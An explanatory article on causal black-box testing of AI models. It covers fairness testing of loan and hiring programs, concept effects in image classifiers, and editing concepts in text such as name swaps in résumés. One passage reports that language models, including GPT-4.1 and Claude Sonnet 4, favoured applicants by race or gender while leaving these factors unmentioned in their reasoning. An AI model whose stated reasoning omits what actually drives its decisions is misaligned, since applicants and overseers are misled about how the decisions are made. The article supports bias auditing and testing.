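# Testing what causes an AI model's decisions when its inputs are images or text: editing one concept at a time

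## How causal tests work when the input is a list of attributes

AI models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. The people affected by these decisions, and those who regulate them, often want to know what the decisions depended on. One way to find out is a causal test, in which the tester runs the model on an input, changes one feature, runs the model again and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ and nothing else has changed, changing that feature caused the difference.

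A causal test needs only black-box access, which means the tester can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The test is simplest when the input is a list of named attributes, such as a loan application with one field for age and another for income. It is much harder when the input is a photograph or a letter, because concepts like "a dog in the background" and "a formal tone" don't have their own fields. Researchers who test models on images and text have to build several things that an attribute list already includes.

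### Why changing one attribute shows causation

In *Fairness Testing* (2017), Galhotra, Brun and Meliou explain the idea with an imaginary program called LOAN. Each application gives a name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and the amount requested, and the program outputs yes or no. Race is simplified to two values, green and purple.

People often check such a program for bias by comparing group averages. If LOAN approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of applicants over 40, the group difference is 10 percentage points. This is easy to compute, but it can miss unequal treatment altogether. Suppose LOAN approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The group difference is zero, but a purple applicant with few savings has a 30% chance of a loan, while a green applicant with the same savings has no chance.

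A causal test runs every possible application twice, once as green and once as purple, with nothing else changed. Assume that savings are distributed the same way in both groups, and that the lottery for purple applicants always gives the same application the same result. Among the 30% of applications with the most savings, the green version always succeeds and the purple version fails 70% of the time, which accounts for 21% of all pairs. Among the remaining 70%, the green version always fails and the purple version succeeds 30% of the time, which accounts for another 21%. Changing race therefore changes the outcome in 42% of pairs. The difference between the groups' success rates is zero because these effects cancel out, whereas the causal test adds them.

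Galhotra and colleagues measure this with the causal discrimination score. For a chosen set of attributes, the score is the fraction of all possible inputs for which changing one or more of those attributes, and nothing else, can change the program's decision. In the example above, the score for race is 0.42.

Software testers usually need an oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with the program's output. Loan decisions may not have one, since nobody knows in advance who will repay. A causal test doesn't need an oracle because it compares the program's outputs with each other. It therefore measures only whether the outputs depend on the input, not whether they are correct. A program that wrongly refuses every applicant scores zero because its output never changes. A high score isn't always a fault either, since a program that tells cats from dogs should depend on the difference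 between them, so someone still has to decide which dependences are objectionable.

### The vocabulary of causes

Setting an application's race field to purple, regardless of its other fields, is an *intervention*. Selecting applications where the field is already purple is only observation, and those applications may differ from the others in many ways. The *individual effect* is the change in output that the intervention causes for a single application. The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects over many applications. When the feature is something like a dog in a photograph, the average effect is called the *causal concept effect*.

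In medicine and social science, nobody can observe a treatment's effect on one individual, because a patient either takes the drug or does not, and the other outcome never happens. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bulbulia, 2024, *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*). Experimenters instead assign treatments at random and compare group averages, which gives the average effect but not the individual ones. Software largely avoids the problem because the tester can run the same application through the program with and without the change, and the first run doesn't affect the second unless the program stores earlier inputs. If the program gives random answers, a mild version of the problem remains, since a changed output may be due to chance.

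A *confounder* is a common cause of two features, which makes them occur together without either causing the other. Suppose that age is a confounder because older applicants more often own a home and also have larger savings. A lending program that reads only the savings field will approve homeowners more often than tenants, although home ownership has no effect on its decisions. In the causal diagrams of *Causality, mediation and time*, an intervention deletes the arrow from the confounder to the changed feature and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If the tester overwrites the home-ownership field, the savings and the decision stay the same.

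A *mediator* is a feature through which one feature affects another feature or the output. If people accumulate savings as they age, and savings improve the chance of getting a loan, then savings are a mediator between age and the loan.

### A case small enough to test completely

A hypothetical lending program takes five yes/no attributes: whether the applicant is purple (rather than green), is over 40, has a job, has large savings and has debts. These make 2⁵ = 32 possible applications. For any one attribute, the 32 form 16 pairs whose members differ only in that attribute. The program approves anyone with a job and large savings, as well as green applicants with a job, small savings and no debts. The tester, who does not know this rule, runs all 32 applications and compares the decisions within each pair.

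| Attribute changed | Pairs with two different decisions (of 16) | Causal discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 10 | 62.5% |
| Has large savings | 6 | 37.5% |
| Is purple | 2 | 12.5% |
| Has debts | 2 | 12.5% |
| Is over 40 | 0 | 0% |

One run of the model on one input is a *query*. Here 32 queries are enough to test all five attributes, because the same 32 outputs are used in all 80 pairs. A pair with two different decisions is a *discordant pair*. Both discordant pairs for race consist of applicants with a job, small savings and no debts, so the unequal treatment occurs only in that group. The finding that age has no effect is final, because the queries cover every possible input.

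Real attribute lists usually allow too many combinations to test them all. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses eight datasets that allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different inputs. At a thousand queries a second, testing every input for the largest would take about 130,000 years. The basic test is still the same. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If its answer changes when the tester changes only the person's age, from 23 to 33, the tester has found a case of discrimination. With longer attribute lists, the tester needs a different way to choose which inputs to run.

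### Themis: sampling and pruning

Galhotra and colleagues built a tool called Themis to make that choice. The user supplies the program, a description of valid inputs, and the desired confidence and margin of error. Themis runs the program on a random valid input, then on versions that differ in the chosen attributes, until the decision changes or no versions are left. It repeats this until the estimated score is precise enough. It stores every result so it never runs the same input twice.

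Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose score exceeds some threshold. This takes much more work, because 20 attributes form more than a million sets, but Themis doesn't have to test them all. If changing race alone flips the decision for 13% of inputs, then changing race, age or both must flip it for at least those 13%. So once Themis finds a set above the threshold, it can skip all the larger sets that contain it.

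The researchers ran Themis on 20 versions of eight systems that predict income or credit standing from two public datasets. Twelve of the 20 came from earlier research that aimed to remove discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, had a group difference of only 0.52% on gender, but changing the gender field flipped its decision for 11.27% of inputs. Changing the race field flipped its decision for 38.40%. Except for logistic regression, the systems with no protection against discrimination generally discriminated less than the protected ones.

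Galhotra and colleagues prove that the exact causal score can never be lower than the group difference, but some of their published estimates are lower (7.20% against 8.90% for gender in one system), presumably because of sampling error. Small gaps between scores therefore mean little. The causal score also counts an input if any other value of the attribute flips the decision, so an attribute with many values has more chances to be counted. This makes the most striking result, a 98.1% score for country and race together in one system, less surprising. Themis also samples evenly from all the inputs the description allows, including applicants no bank would ever see. For a bank that cares only about its own customers, the researchers define a separate measure, *apparent discrimination*, which applies the same scores to a realistic subset of inputs.

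They report that pruning cuts the number of tests by two to three orders of magnitude. This claim rests on average reductions by a factor of 2,849 for group differences and 148 for causal scores, but a few very large savings raise both averages. The geometric means, which are less affected by extremes, are 151 and 26.4. For one system, the factor was only 1.2. Pruning begins only when Themis has found a small set of attributes above the threshold, so it helps most with programs that discriminate heavily and least with those that are close to fair.

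### When one attribute should move another

So far the tester has changed one field and left the others alone, but sometimes other fields have to change too. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record that lists a man's family relationship as "husband". If the tester changes his sex to female, the relationship has to become "wife", or the two fields will contradict each other.

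An attribute can affect a decision indirectly through another attribute, called a mediator, and a test that holds the mediator fixed misses that effect. Akash and colleagues examine a small hiring program whose only inputs are an applicant's college rank and years of experience. In their simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank, and a higher number is worse. The program hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. An applicant with 12 years of experience and a college rank of 15 scores −3 and is hired. If the same applicant belonged to that ethnic group, the rank would be 20 and the score −8, and the program would reject them. When the researchers changed ethnicity and updated the rank to match, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants (7.5%). Changing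 ethnicity while holding the rank fixed would have changed no decisions.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. *CAFÉ* (2025), a black-box method for checking whether a model has unlearned a feature, uses the standard names for them. The *total effect* includes changes in everything downstream of the changed attribute, while the *direct effect* holds the mediators fixed. A tester can use the direct effect to check whether the program itself uses ethnicity. To learn whether applicants would fare differently had they belonged to another group, she needs the total effect. Estimating it requires a view about what causes what in the world, which she can't get by querying the program.

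Most fairness tests change only the attribute being tested. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) argue that this is adequate when the attribute has only weak statistical links to the others, and that stronger links call for a generative model that adjusts the related fields. Their results suggest that weak links don't always make the simple change adequate. They checked whether each altered record still obeyed patterns they had mined from the dataset. On data about criminal defendants, where the links were very weak, at least 99% of records passed after the simple change. On German credit data, the links also counted as weak by their threshold, but only 45% of records passed when sex alone was changed, against 85% when a model rewrote other fields too. That model altered the records far more, however, and the more fields change, the harder it is to attribute a changed decision to sex.

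### Causal Testing: starting from a failure

Themis measures whether a chosen attribute affects the outcome, but a programmer debugging a crash knows the outcome and needs to find its cause. *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) presents Holmes, a tool for this problem. Holmes takes a failing test, generates many small variations on its input, runs them all, and reports the passing variations closest to the original. In the paper's worked example, a real defect in a Java library, the program rejects a hexadecimal number that begins with "0X" but accepts one that begins with "0x". The capital letter causes the failure, so the programmer can go straight to the line that checks only for the lower-case form.

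The "closest" inputs may be those that differ by only a few characters or those on which the program executes nearly the same steps. Comparing steps requires access to the program's internals, so that part of the method is not black-box. Unlike Themis, Causal Testing also needs an oracle. It uses the expected result from the failing test and assumes that a small change to the input does not change the right answer, which will sometimes be false.

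The evidence that Holmes helps is modest. In an experiment, 37 developers identified the cause of a defect 86% of the time with the tool and 80% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Johnson and colleagues also reviewed 330 real defects by hand. They felt able to judge 139 of them, found that the method applied to 99, and thought it would help with 76. Of those 76, they expected 47 to need overnight computing or a cloud service.

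McQueary, Mim and colleagues (2024), in *Py-holmes*, extended the approach to neural networks. In their example, the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels instead of a list of meaningful attributes, and the model misreads the handwritten 5 it shows. The tool calculates how each pixel would have to change to reduce the model's error, which again requires access to the model's internals. It then adjusts the whole image that way in small steps until the model gets it right. The result is hundreds of small changes in brightness. A person has to look at a map of those changes and guess what they mean, in this case that the model handles 5s badly when the strokes avoid certain areas. McQueary and colleagues describe the altered images as unnatural, and they were still designing a study of whether the tool helps its users.

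### What an attribute list supplies and an image does not

All the tests on loan and job applications rely on four things that come with the list of attributes: the variables, the values each can take, a way to set one variable without changing the others, and a set of possible inputs that the tester can count.

A photograph supplies all four things for its individual pixel values, but none of them for the concepts people want to know about, such as the dog in the picture or a person's gender. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each number is a variable with 256 possible values, the tester can overwrite any one of them, and the number of possible images is finite, though it has more than 362,000 digits.

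| What the tester needs | Loan application | Photograph with a dog in it |
|---|---|---|
| The variables | Named fields | No field for "dog", and no agreed list of what else the image contains |
| Their values | Race is green or purple | "Dog" covers any breed, size, pose and position |
| A way to set one alone | Overwrite the field | Removing the dog changes thousands of pixels, and someone must invent what was behind it |
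| A countable space | 32 inputs in the small case | Nearly all possible pixel grids are noise, and nobody can list the ones that are photographs |

Text has the same problem as images. Making a letter formal means rewriting most of its sentences, and the new version may also be longer, be more polite or leave something out. A feature that a person can name but that is spread over many pixels or words is called a *concept*. To intervene on a concept, a tester needs a person, a program or a generative model to edit the image or text, and a way to find out what else the edit changed.

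## What it means to change one concept

To test whether a dog in the background affects a model's decision, a tester first has to decide what counts as adding a dog and what must stay the same. Different choices can give different results.

### Concepts as the causes of an image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the causal concept effect its name and formula. They treat an image as the result of a process. A street contains cars, bicycles and a certain kind of light, and a camera turns all of this into pixels. In symbols:

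I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε)

Here I is the image, and each C is a concept that equals 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The noise ε covers everything else that affects the pixels, such as the exact camera angle. The process g turns the concepts and noise into an image. A separate equation generates all the concepts together, since some, such as cars and bicycles, often appear in the same pictures. Equations like these, which state how each variable results from its causes and from random noise, form a *structural causal model*.

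To intervene on C₀, the tester lets the model generate all the concepts, overwrites C₀ with the value she wants, and then produces the image. The causal concept effect is:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

The tested model is f, its output for the image is f(I), and E_g is the average over the images that the process g produces. The expression do(C₀ = 1) means intervening to set the concept to 1. The effect is the average output with the concept present minus the average output with it absent. If a classifier gives the label "bicycle" an average probability of 0.62 when every street has a car and 0.60 when none does, the effect of cars is 0.02. For a concept with more than two values, such as colour, the same formula compares two values at a time.

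Individual effects can cancel out in this average, unlike in the causal discrimination score. If cars raise the probability by 0.3 in half the images and lower it by 0.3 in the other half, the causal concept effect is zero. A tester who finds an effect of zero should therefore look at the individual effects before concluding that the model ignores the concept.

The effect also depends on g. Goyal and colleagues contrast the natural process behind street photographs with a controlled process that pastes one fixed picture of a car onto existing images. Cars in real streets vary in size, cast shadows and hide parts of other objects. The pasted car does none of this. A classifier might react to real cars and ignore the pasted one, or the reverse. Each result would correctly measure the effect of cars under its own process, so a figure for "the effect of cars" means little unless the tester also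 states how the cars got into the images.

The formula assumes that the tester can overwrite one concept without changing the others. As Goyal and colleagues point out, this can fail when concepts are mutually exclusive. If "day" and "night" are separate concepts, setting "night" to 1 in a daytime picture describes an image that cannot exist. The tester can fix this by merging them into one concept, time of day. Partial overlaps are harder to fix. A tester might reasonably list formality and slang as two concepts, but a letter full of slang can't become formal and keep its slang.

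### A concept can predict the output without affecting it

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the need for their measure with pictures that each contain a single coloured bar. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then switched the colour of the bar in each test picture without changing its position or width. The network made the same prediction for both versions, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero.

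TCAV, a widely used score, gave colour the highest possible value, 1.0. To compute it, a tester collects examples with and without the concept and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) defines the score as the fraction of a class's training examples for which a tiny step in that direction raises the network's score for the class. A value of 1.0 means that the class score rose for every example, even if only slightly, so TCAV does not measure the size of an effect. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the strong correlation between colour and direction made the score misleading. TCAV also requires access to the network's internals.

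Comparing the network's average output for red bars and green bars would also have been misleading. Suppose half the bars are horizontal and the network classifies every bar correctly from its direction alone. Since 90% of red bars and 10% of green bars are horizontal, the average probability of "horizontal" is 0.9 for red bars and 0.1 for green bars. The difference is 0.8, even though the network doesn't use colour.

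This comparison can't even separate networks that use colour from networks that don't. When the researchers made 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars red, colour had no true effect on their network's output. The difference in averages was still 0.21, and a perfect network that ignored colour would have shown 0.20. When they made 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars red, the network did rely on colour, with a true effect of 0.58. The difference in averages was 1.00, but a perfect network that ignored colour would have shown 0.98. In both cases, the difference mostly reflects how the researchers coloured the data.

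### Estimating the effect with an image generator

Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between intervening on pixels and intervening on concepts. Changing pixels is easy, but there are far too many combinations to try. There are many fewer combinations of concepts (20 yes/no concepts allow about a million), but changing even one concept requires a way to produce a new image.

For the bars, the researchers could redraw the picture. For photographs, they trained a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another (the decoder) rebuilds an image from that list. In the version they used, the decoder also receives the value of the concept and the image's class, so a user can switch the concept and leave the list unchanged.

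The autoencoder provides two ways to estimate the effect. The first decodes a random list of numbers twice, once with the concept and once without it, and compares the tested model's outputs for the two generated images. The second encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept switched, and compares the model's output for the real image with its output for the generated one. Only the second method can measure the effect for a particular photograph.

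To check the estimates, the researchers needed data where they knew the right answer. Besides the bars, they used photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted on, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When the scenes were easy to tell apart, the classifiers tended to ignore the object.

| Concept, and how often it appears in each class | True effect | Two generated images | Real image against generated image | Difference in averages, no intervention |
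|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: 60% of horizontal bars, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red: 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Red: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Object: 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Estimates from comparing two generated images are close to the true effect in every case. Estimates from comparing a real image with a generated one are often about half the true effect, and in one case only a tenth of it, which would have led a tester to conclude that the network hardly used colour. The second method is weaker because the two images differ in whatever the decoder fails to reproduce as well as in the concept.

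Another experiment tested classifiers that label photographs of celebrities as male or female. In one example, a classifier assigned a 0.88 probability of being a woman to a woman wearing glasses and 0.40 to a generated version of her without glasses, an individual effect of 0.48. This classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For a classifier trained on data where those shares were 60% and 40%, the effect in another example was only 0.02.

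For the effect of blonde hair on these classifiers, the estimates from real images were much closer to the reference values (0.51 against 0.52 in the most biased data). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true effects were unknown and the reference values were themselves estimates. The researchers calculated them in the same way, by comparing real images with images from another generator.

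When the true effects are unknown, Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generator. The tester can estimate the effect of a concept that must matter, such as the class label itself, and of one that can't matter, such as a label assigned by coin toss. On a dataset of coloured digits, they measured an effect of 0.152 for the digit itself, where the maximum was 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. A generator that fails either check is faulty, but one that passes both may still give wrong estimates for other concepts.

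### One name for several different changes

The instruction "add a dog" is incomplete, even for a perfect editor. Spirtes and Scheines analyse a medical version of this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Suppose that researchers find a link between total cholesterol and heart disease, without knowing that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which helps to prevent it. Someone can have a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, or the reverse. In the paper's invented numbers, the risk of heart disease is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

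So setting total cholesterol to "medium" has no single effect. Based on the other numbers in the example, the population's average risk is about 0.48. If half the patients reach the medium level in each way, their average risk is 0.45, and the treatment seems slightly helpful. If the split instead matches how common the two types already are among people with medium cholesterol, the average is 0.61, and the treatment seems harmful.

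Spirtes and Scheines think it would be honest to report the whole range of effects, to average them using stated probabilities for each way of making the change, or to answer "can't tell". Reporting only 0.1 or only 0.8 would be misleading, but a randomised trial would do this if its drug made the change in only one of the two ways, and the trial's data would not reveal the problem. A tester who makes all her edits with one image generator has the same problem. If the generator always adds a golden retriever on a lawn, she has measured only the effect of adding a golden retriever on a lawn.

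In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a heart disease risk of 0.3. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is now *determinate*, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the doctor reaches that level. However, HDL also causes another disease, whose risk is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so the effect of the same change on that disease still depends on how the doctor makes it. Similarly, a concept may have a well-defined effect on one AI model and not on another.

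### Grouping images by their effects

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) start with a behaviour, such as a neuron firing or a person pressing a button, and ask which feature of an image causes it. They put two images in the same group if the behaviour would be equally likely whichever one was shown. The *visual cause* of the behaviour is the variable that records which group an image belongs to.

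In one example, images contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Horizontal bars make the behaviour more likely. Vertical bars have no effect on the behaviour, but they predict it just as well because a hidden factor produces both. Drawing a vertical bar on an image does not change the hidden factor, so it does not change the behaviour. Grouping images by their effect on the behaviour therefore separates those with a horizontal bar from those without one. The bar's position and the random specks around it do not affect the grouping.

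Chalupka and colleagues point out that pixels constitute the features of an image rather than cause them, as atoms constitute a table. Adding a horizontal bar therefore requires changing some pixels. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015), defines setting a visual cause to some value as changing the pixels to any image in the corresponding group. The groups are defined so that every image in a group has the same effect, so the ambiguity in the cholesterol example cannot arise.

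In their 2014 paper, Chalupka and colleagues also require that an intervention on the cause leave the correlated, non-causal features unchanged. They accept that this is sometimes impossible because features can share pixels. For example, adding a black bar makes an image darker on average unless the editor brightens something else. They trained a program to look for the smallest change that would move an image into another group, hoping that small changes would disturb little else. At first, about 40% of its edits failed to change the behaviour as intended, but this fell to about 6% after 20 rounds of training.

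Grouping images by their effect is precise but tells testers little about an AI model. An image classifier's output usually depends on the image alone, so each group is just the set of images that get the same output. The visual cause of the answer "dog" is then whatever the classifier calls a dog, and that group may not match any concept people have a word for. Testers usually want to know about a concept that already has a name, such as gender or formality, and the changes covered by that name may not all have the same effect.

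Changing a concept in a given input has a well-defined effect on a model's output if every way of making the change gives the same output. A tester can partly check this by adding five different dogs to the same photograph, one at a time. If the output is the same each time, she has some evidence that adding a dog has a single effect, although a sixth dog might give a different output. If the outputs differ, she can choose a narrower concept, such as "a small dog on the sofa", report the range, or report an average and state which mixture of dogs it covers. Whether the effect is well defined can also depend on which output she measures. The five dogs may change a classifier's probability by different amounts but all lead to the same yes/no decision.

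### Total and direct effects of a concept

As with attribute lists, the tester must also choose between the total effect, in which mediators change along with the concept, and the direct effect, in which they stay fixed. A hypothetical model scores résumés out of 100. The score depends on the applicant's first name, which indicates gender, and on whether the work history has a gap.

| | No gap | Gap |
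|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 70 | 60 |
| Woman's name | 68 | 54 |

Suppose gender influences work history, so that 10% of the men and 40% of the women have a gap, and that nothing else about the applicants differs. Work history is then a mediator between gender and the score. Men score 69 on average and women 62.4, so the total effect of being a woman is −6.6 points.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains two ways to hold work history fixed when measuring the direct effect. The *controlled* direct effect gives every applicant the same value of the mediator. Here it is −2 points if nobody has a gap and −6 points if everybody does. The *natural* direct effect leaves each applicant with the value they would have had anyway and changes only the reported gender. Putting women's names on the men's résumés changes the result by −2.4 points on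 average. On the women's résumés, the average difference between women's and men's names is −3.6 points, because more of these résumés have gaps.

The formula for the causal concept effect measures a direct effect, at least with respect to the other concepts on the list. It overwrites C₀ after the other concepts already have their values, so they don't change in response. Goyal and colleagues' example of a good edit fits this reading. To test whether a "doctor" classifier depends on gender, they would replace the male doctors in a picture with female doctors in the same clothes and positions.

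*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) also describes an image as the product of concepts and other factors, but it lets a change in one concept spread to the concepts it causes. In the paper's tests on photographs of faces, making a person old also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the image generator alters the photograph to match. This gives a total effect, but the result depends on the accuracy of the causal diagram. The researchers used a language model to set the direction of the diagram's arrows and added some constraints by hand.

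### Can anyone change only a person's sex or race?

The résumé example treats gender as one variable and work history as another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a philosopher and a law professor, argue that this is a mistake for categories like sex and race. They discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and only 35% of the women. This gap arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into, and it disappeared within individual departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a diagram of this case in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, and he treats the direct effect as discrimination.

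A diagram like this assumes *modularity*, meaning that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. Without modularity, separating the direct effect from the indirect one makes no sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex isn't modular. In their view, many things that researchers list as effects of sex, such as more men applying to study mathematics, are part of what sex is as a social status, just as hydrogen atoms are part of water. If we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, the result is no longer water, and we can learn little from its properties about how water behaves.

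Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the idea with religion. A causal diagram might have one box for "Catholic" and another for "attends Sunday Mass", with an arrow between them. Modularity would then imply that all Catholics could go to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. They find this absurd. They accept that plenty of Catholics skip Mass, but argue that studying those people does not isolate the effect of Catholicism from the effect of Mass, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

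Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree that race isn't a single fixed trait, but they conclude more hopefully that researchers can study its elements one at a time. They recommend two designs. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, and the other compares members of the same group who differ in a changeable element. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses this approach but cautions that the researcher may be manipulating the conditions in which people encounter race, which seems different from manipulating race or its elements.

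Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. This suits the case of an employer reading an application. But Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that past discrimination may have kept the applicant from gaining qualifications, which the current employer's perception of the applicant cannot explain. Replacing "race" with "the employer's perception of race" in a causal diagram therefore removes the path from race through past discrimination to qualifications.

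### What a test of a name can show

Weinberger defends experiments in which researchers send employers similar résumés under different names. In the best-known one, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned names that people associate with white or Black Americans and found that the names affected how many applicants got a call back. The experiment changed a signal for race rather than anyone's race. Weinberger argues that this is enough to detect one kind of discrimination, even if race is a social construct.

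For an AI model, the reply is very strong when the conclusion is about the name. A tester who replaces "James" with "Emily" and changes no other character has specified the change completely. If the score falls, the new name caused it, unless the fall came from randomness in the model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument doesn't undermine this conclusion, because the conclusion isn't about sex and would hold even if "Emily" had no connection with gender.

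Attributing a name's effect to gender takes more evidence, because names can also suggest a person's age, class or ethnicity. Weinberger accepts that the experiment needs a convincing argument that the names differ only in what they convey about race. "A woman's name" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, much like "medium cholesterol". A tester can easily run the model on many names. If very different women's names all lower the score by similar amounts, gender is the most likely explanation. If some lower it and others raise it, she should report the effects of the names instead of a single effect of gender.

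A name test also misses any effect of gender that comes through other parts of the résumé. Suppose the developer removes names from the résumé model's input, and the model now gives 70 points to every résumé without a gap and 60 to every résumé with one. Changing the name has no effect, but women still score 3 points less than men on average because more of them have gaps. Weinberger makes a similar point about redlining, which relies on proxies for race, and he limits his defence to cases where someone detects a person's race and responds to it.

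Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest when a tester tries to divide up the effect of gender. In the original résumé model, a woman's name lowers the score by 2 points on a résumé without a gap and by 6 points on one with a gap. The causal test measures both effects correctly, but they can be described in two ways. Either the model penalises women more when they have gaps, or it treats a gap as worse when a woman has it, perhaps because it associates women's gaps with childcare. On the second description, holding the gap fixed doesn't remove gender from it, because a gap means something different on a woman's résumé. No further query can show which description is right, because both predict the same four scores.

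Researchers still disagree about whether race can count as a cause. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues that the conditions for inferring that something is a cause often don't hold for race, so it is reasonable to withhold judgement. A tester can withhold judgement and still report what happens when she changes a name, but she can't avoid the question of which effects are discriminatory. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) argues that even very careful experiments leave researchers with theoretical and moral questions about what racial discrimination is. For the résumé model without names, for example, someone still has to decide whether it is fair to deduct 10 points for a career gap when women have four times as many gaps.

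## Editing a concept in a text

A *concept edit* is a change to a text or image meant to alter one concept and leave everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged. The *editor* is whoever or whatever makes the edit. For text, this can be a person, a language model or a program that swaps words. If the edit also alters something that doesn't depend on the concept, that is an *unintended change*, and different editors tend to make different ones.

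*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented restaurant review as an example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To test how much the service affects a model that predicts star ratings from reviews, a tester has to edit the review so that it describes good service, without changing what it says about the food and decor.

### Swapping words

The simplest edit replaces "rude" with "friendly". The tester knows exactly which characters changed, and the edit gives the same result every time. But the review now reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but friendly waiter", where "but" suggests that a friendly waiter is a drawback. If the predicted rating barely rises, the cause could be the odd sentence rather than service having little effect on the rating.

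A program that swaps adjectives from a list also misses reviews that describe the service in other ways, such as "we waited an hour for menus". Testers can avoid both problems with a template, such as "The food was excellent. The waiter was ___." Every version is then grammatical, but the results apply only to sentences like the template.

For concepts like gender and race, testers usually swap names and pronouns. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of an automated search for biases in seven language models. In its hiring task, a model reads a résumé and a job description and decides whether to interview the applicant. The 1,336 inputs came from an earlier audit by Karvonen and Marks. For each concept, a language model wrote two versions of an input, one making the concept more prominent and one removing it, and the researchers compared the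 interview rates.

One concept was the race that an applicant's name suggests. Four of the seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, interviewed applicants whose names are associated with Black people 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often, without giving race as a reason.

Even a concept that seems easy to edit, such as gender, can be edited in several ways. Some edits changed pronouns ("He/him" to "She/her"), others changed first names ("Neil" to "Neila"), and others added explicit markers such as "male Director". Arcuschin and colleagues treated differently worded edits as separate concepts. For Claude Sonnet 4, four of these gender concepts had significant effects that went unmentioned in its reasoning. All four favoured women, by 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 5.1 points.

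The agreement in direction is good evidence that gender affects this model's decisions. The differences in size are harder to interpret. They may be due to chance, since about a third of the effects that the researchers detected across all their tasks had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. They may also arise because each edit changes more than gender. "Neila" is a much rarer name than "Neil". A line giving the applicant's pronouns also shows that the applicant lists pronouns, whichever ones they are. Almost nobody writes "male Director" on a résumé, so the model may react to the strange phrase as well as to gender.

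Since names also suggest age and class, a careless choice of names can make an effect of either look like an effect of gender. Suppose a model scores the same résumé under four names:

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Popular in the 1950s | Gary: 64 | Linda: 62 |
| Popular in the 2000s | Liam: 70 | Chloe: 68 |

A tester who compares Liam with Linda finds that the woman's name lowers the score by 8 points. Only 2 of those points come from gender, and the other 6 come from generation. Comparing names from the same generation, such as Liam with Chloe and Gary with Linda, removes the effect of generation. But the tester can match names only on the associations she has thought of. Asking people what each name suggests is a reasonable way to start finding others, although a language model may have learned different associations.

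### Rewriting by people

A person who edits the lobster review to make the waiter friendly will notice that "but" no longer fits. In Abraham and colleagues' version, it becomes "and". Their example includes edits for all four concepts they study: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept can be positive, negative or unmentioned.

| Goal of the edit | Resulting review | Stars |
|---|---|---|
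| None (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Make service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Remove service | Excellent lobster and decor. | 5 |
| Make food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Make ambiance negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |
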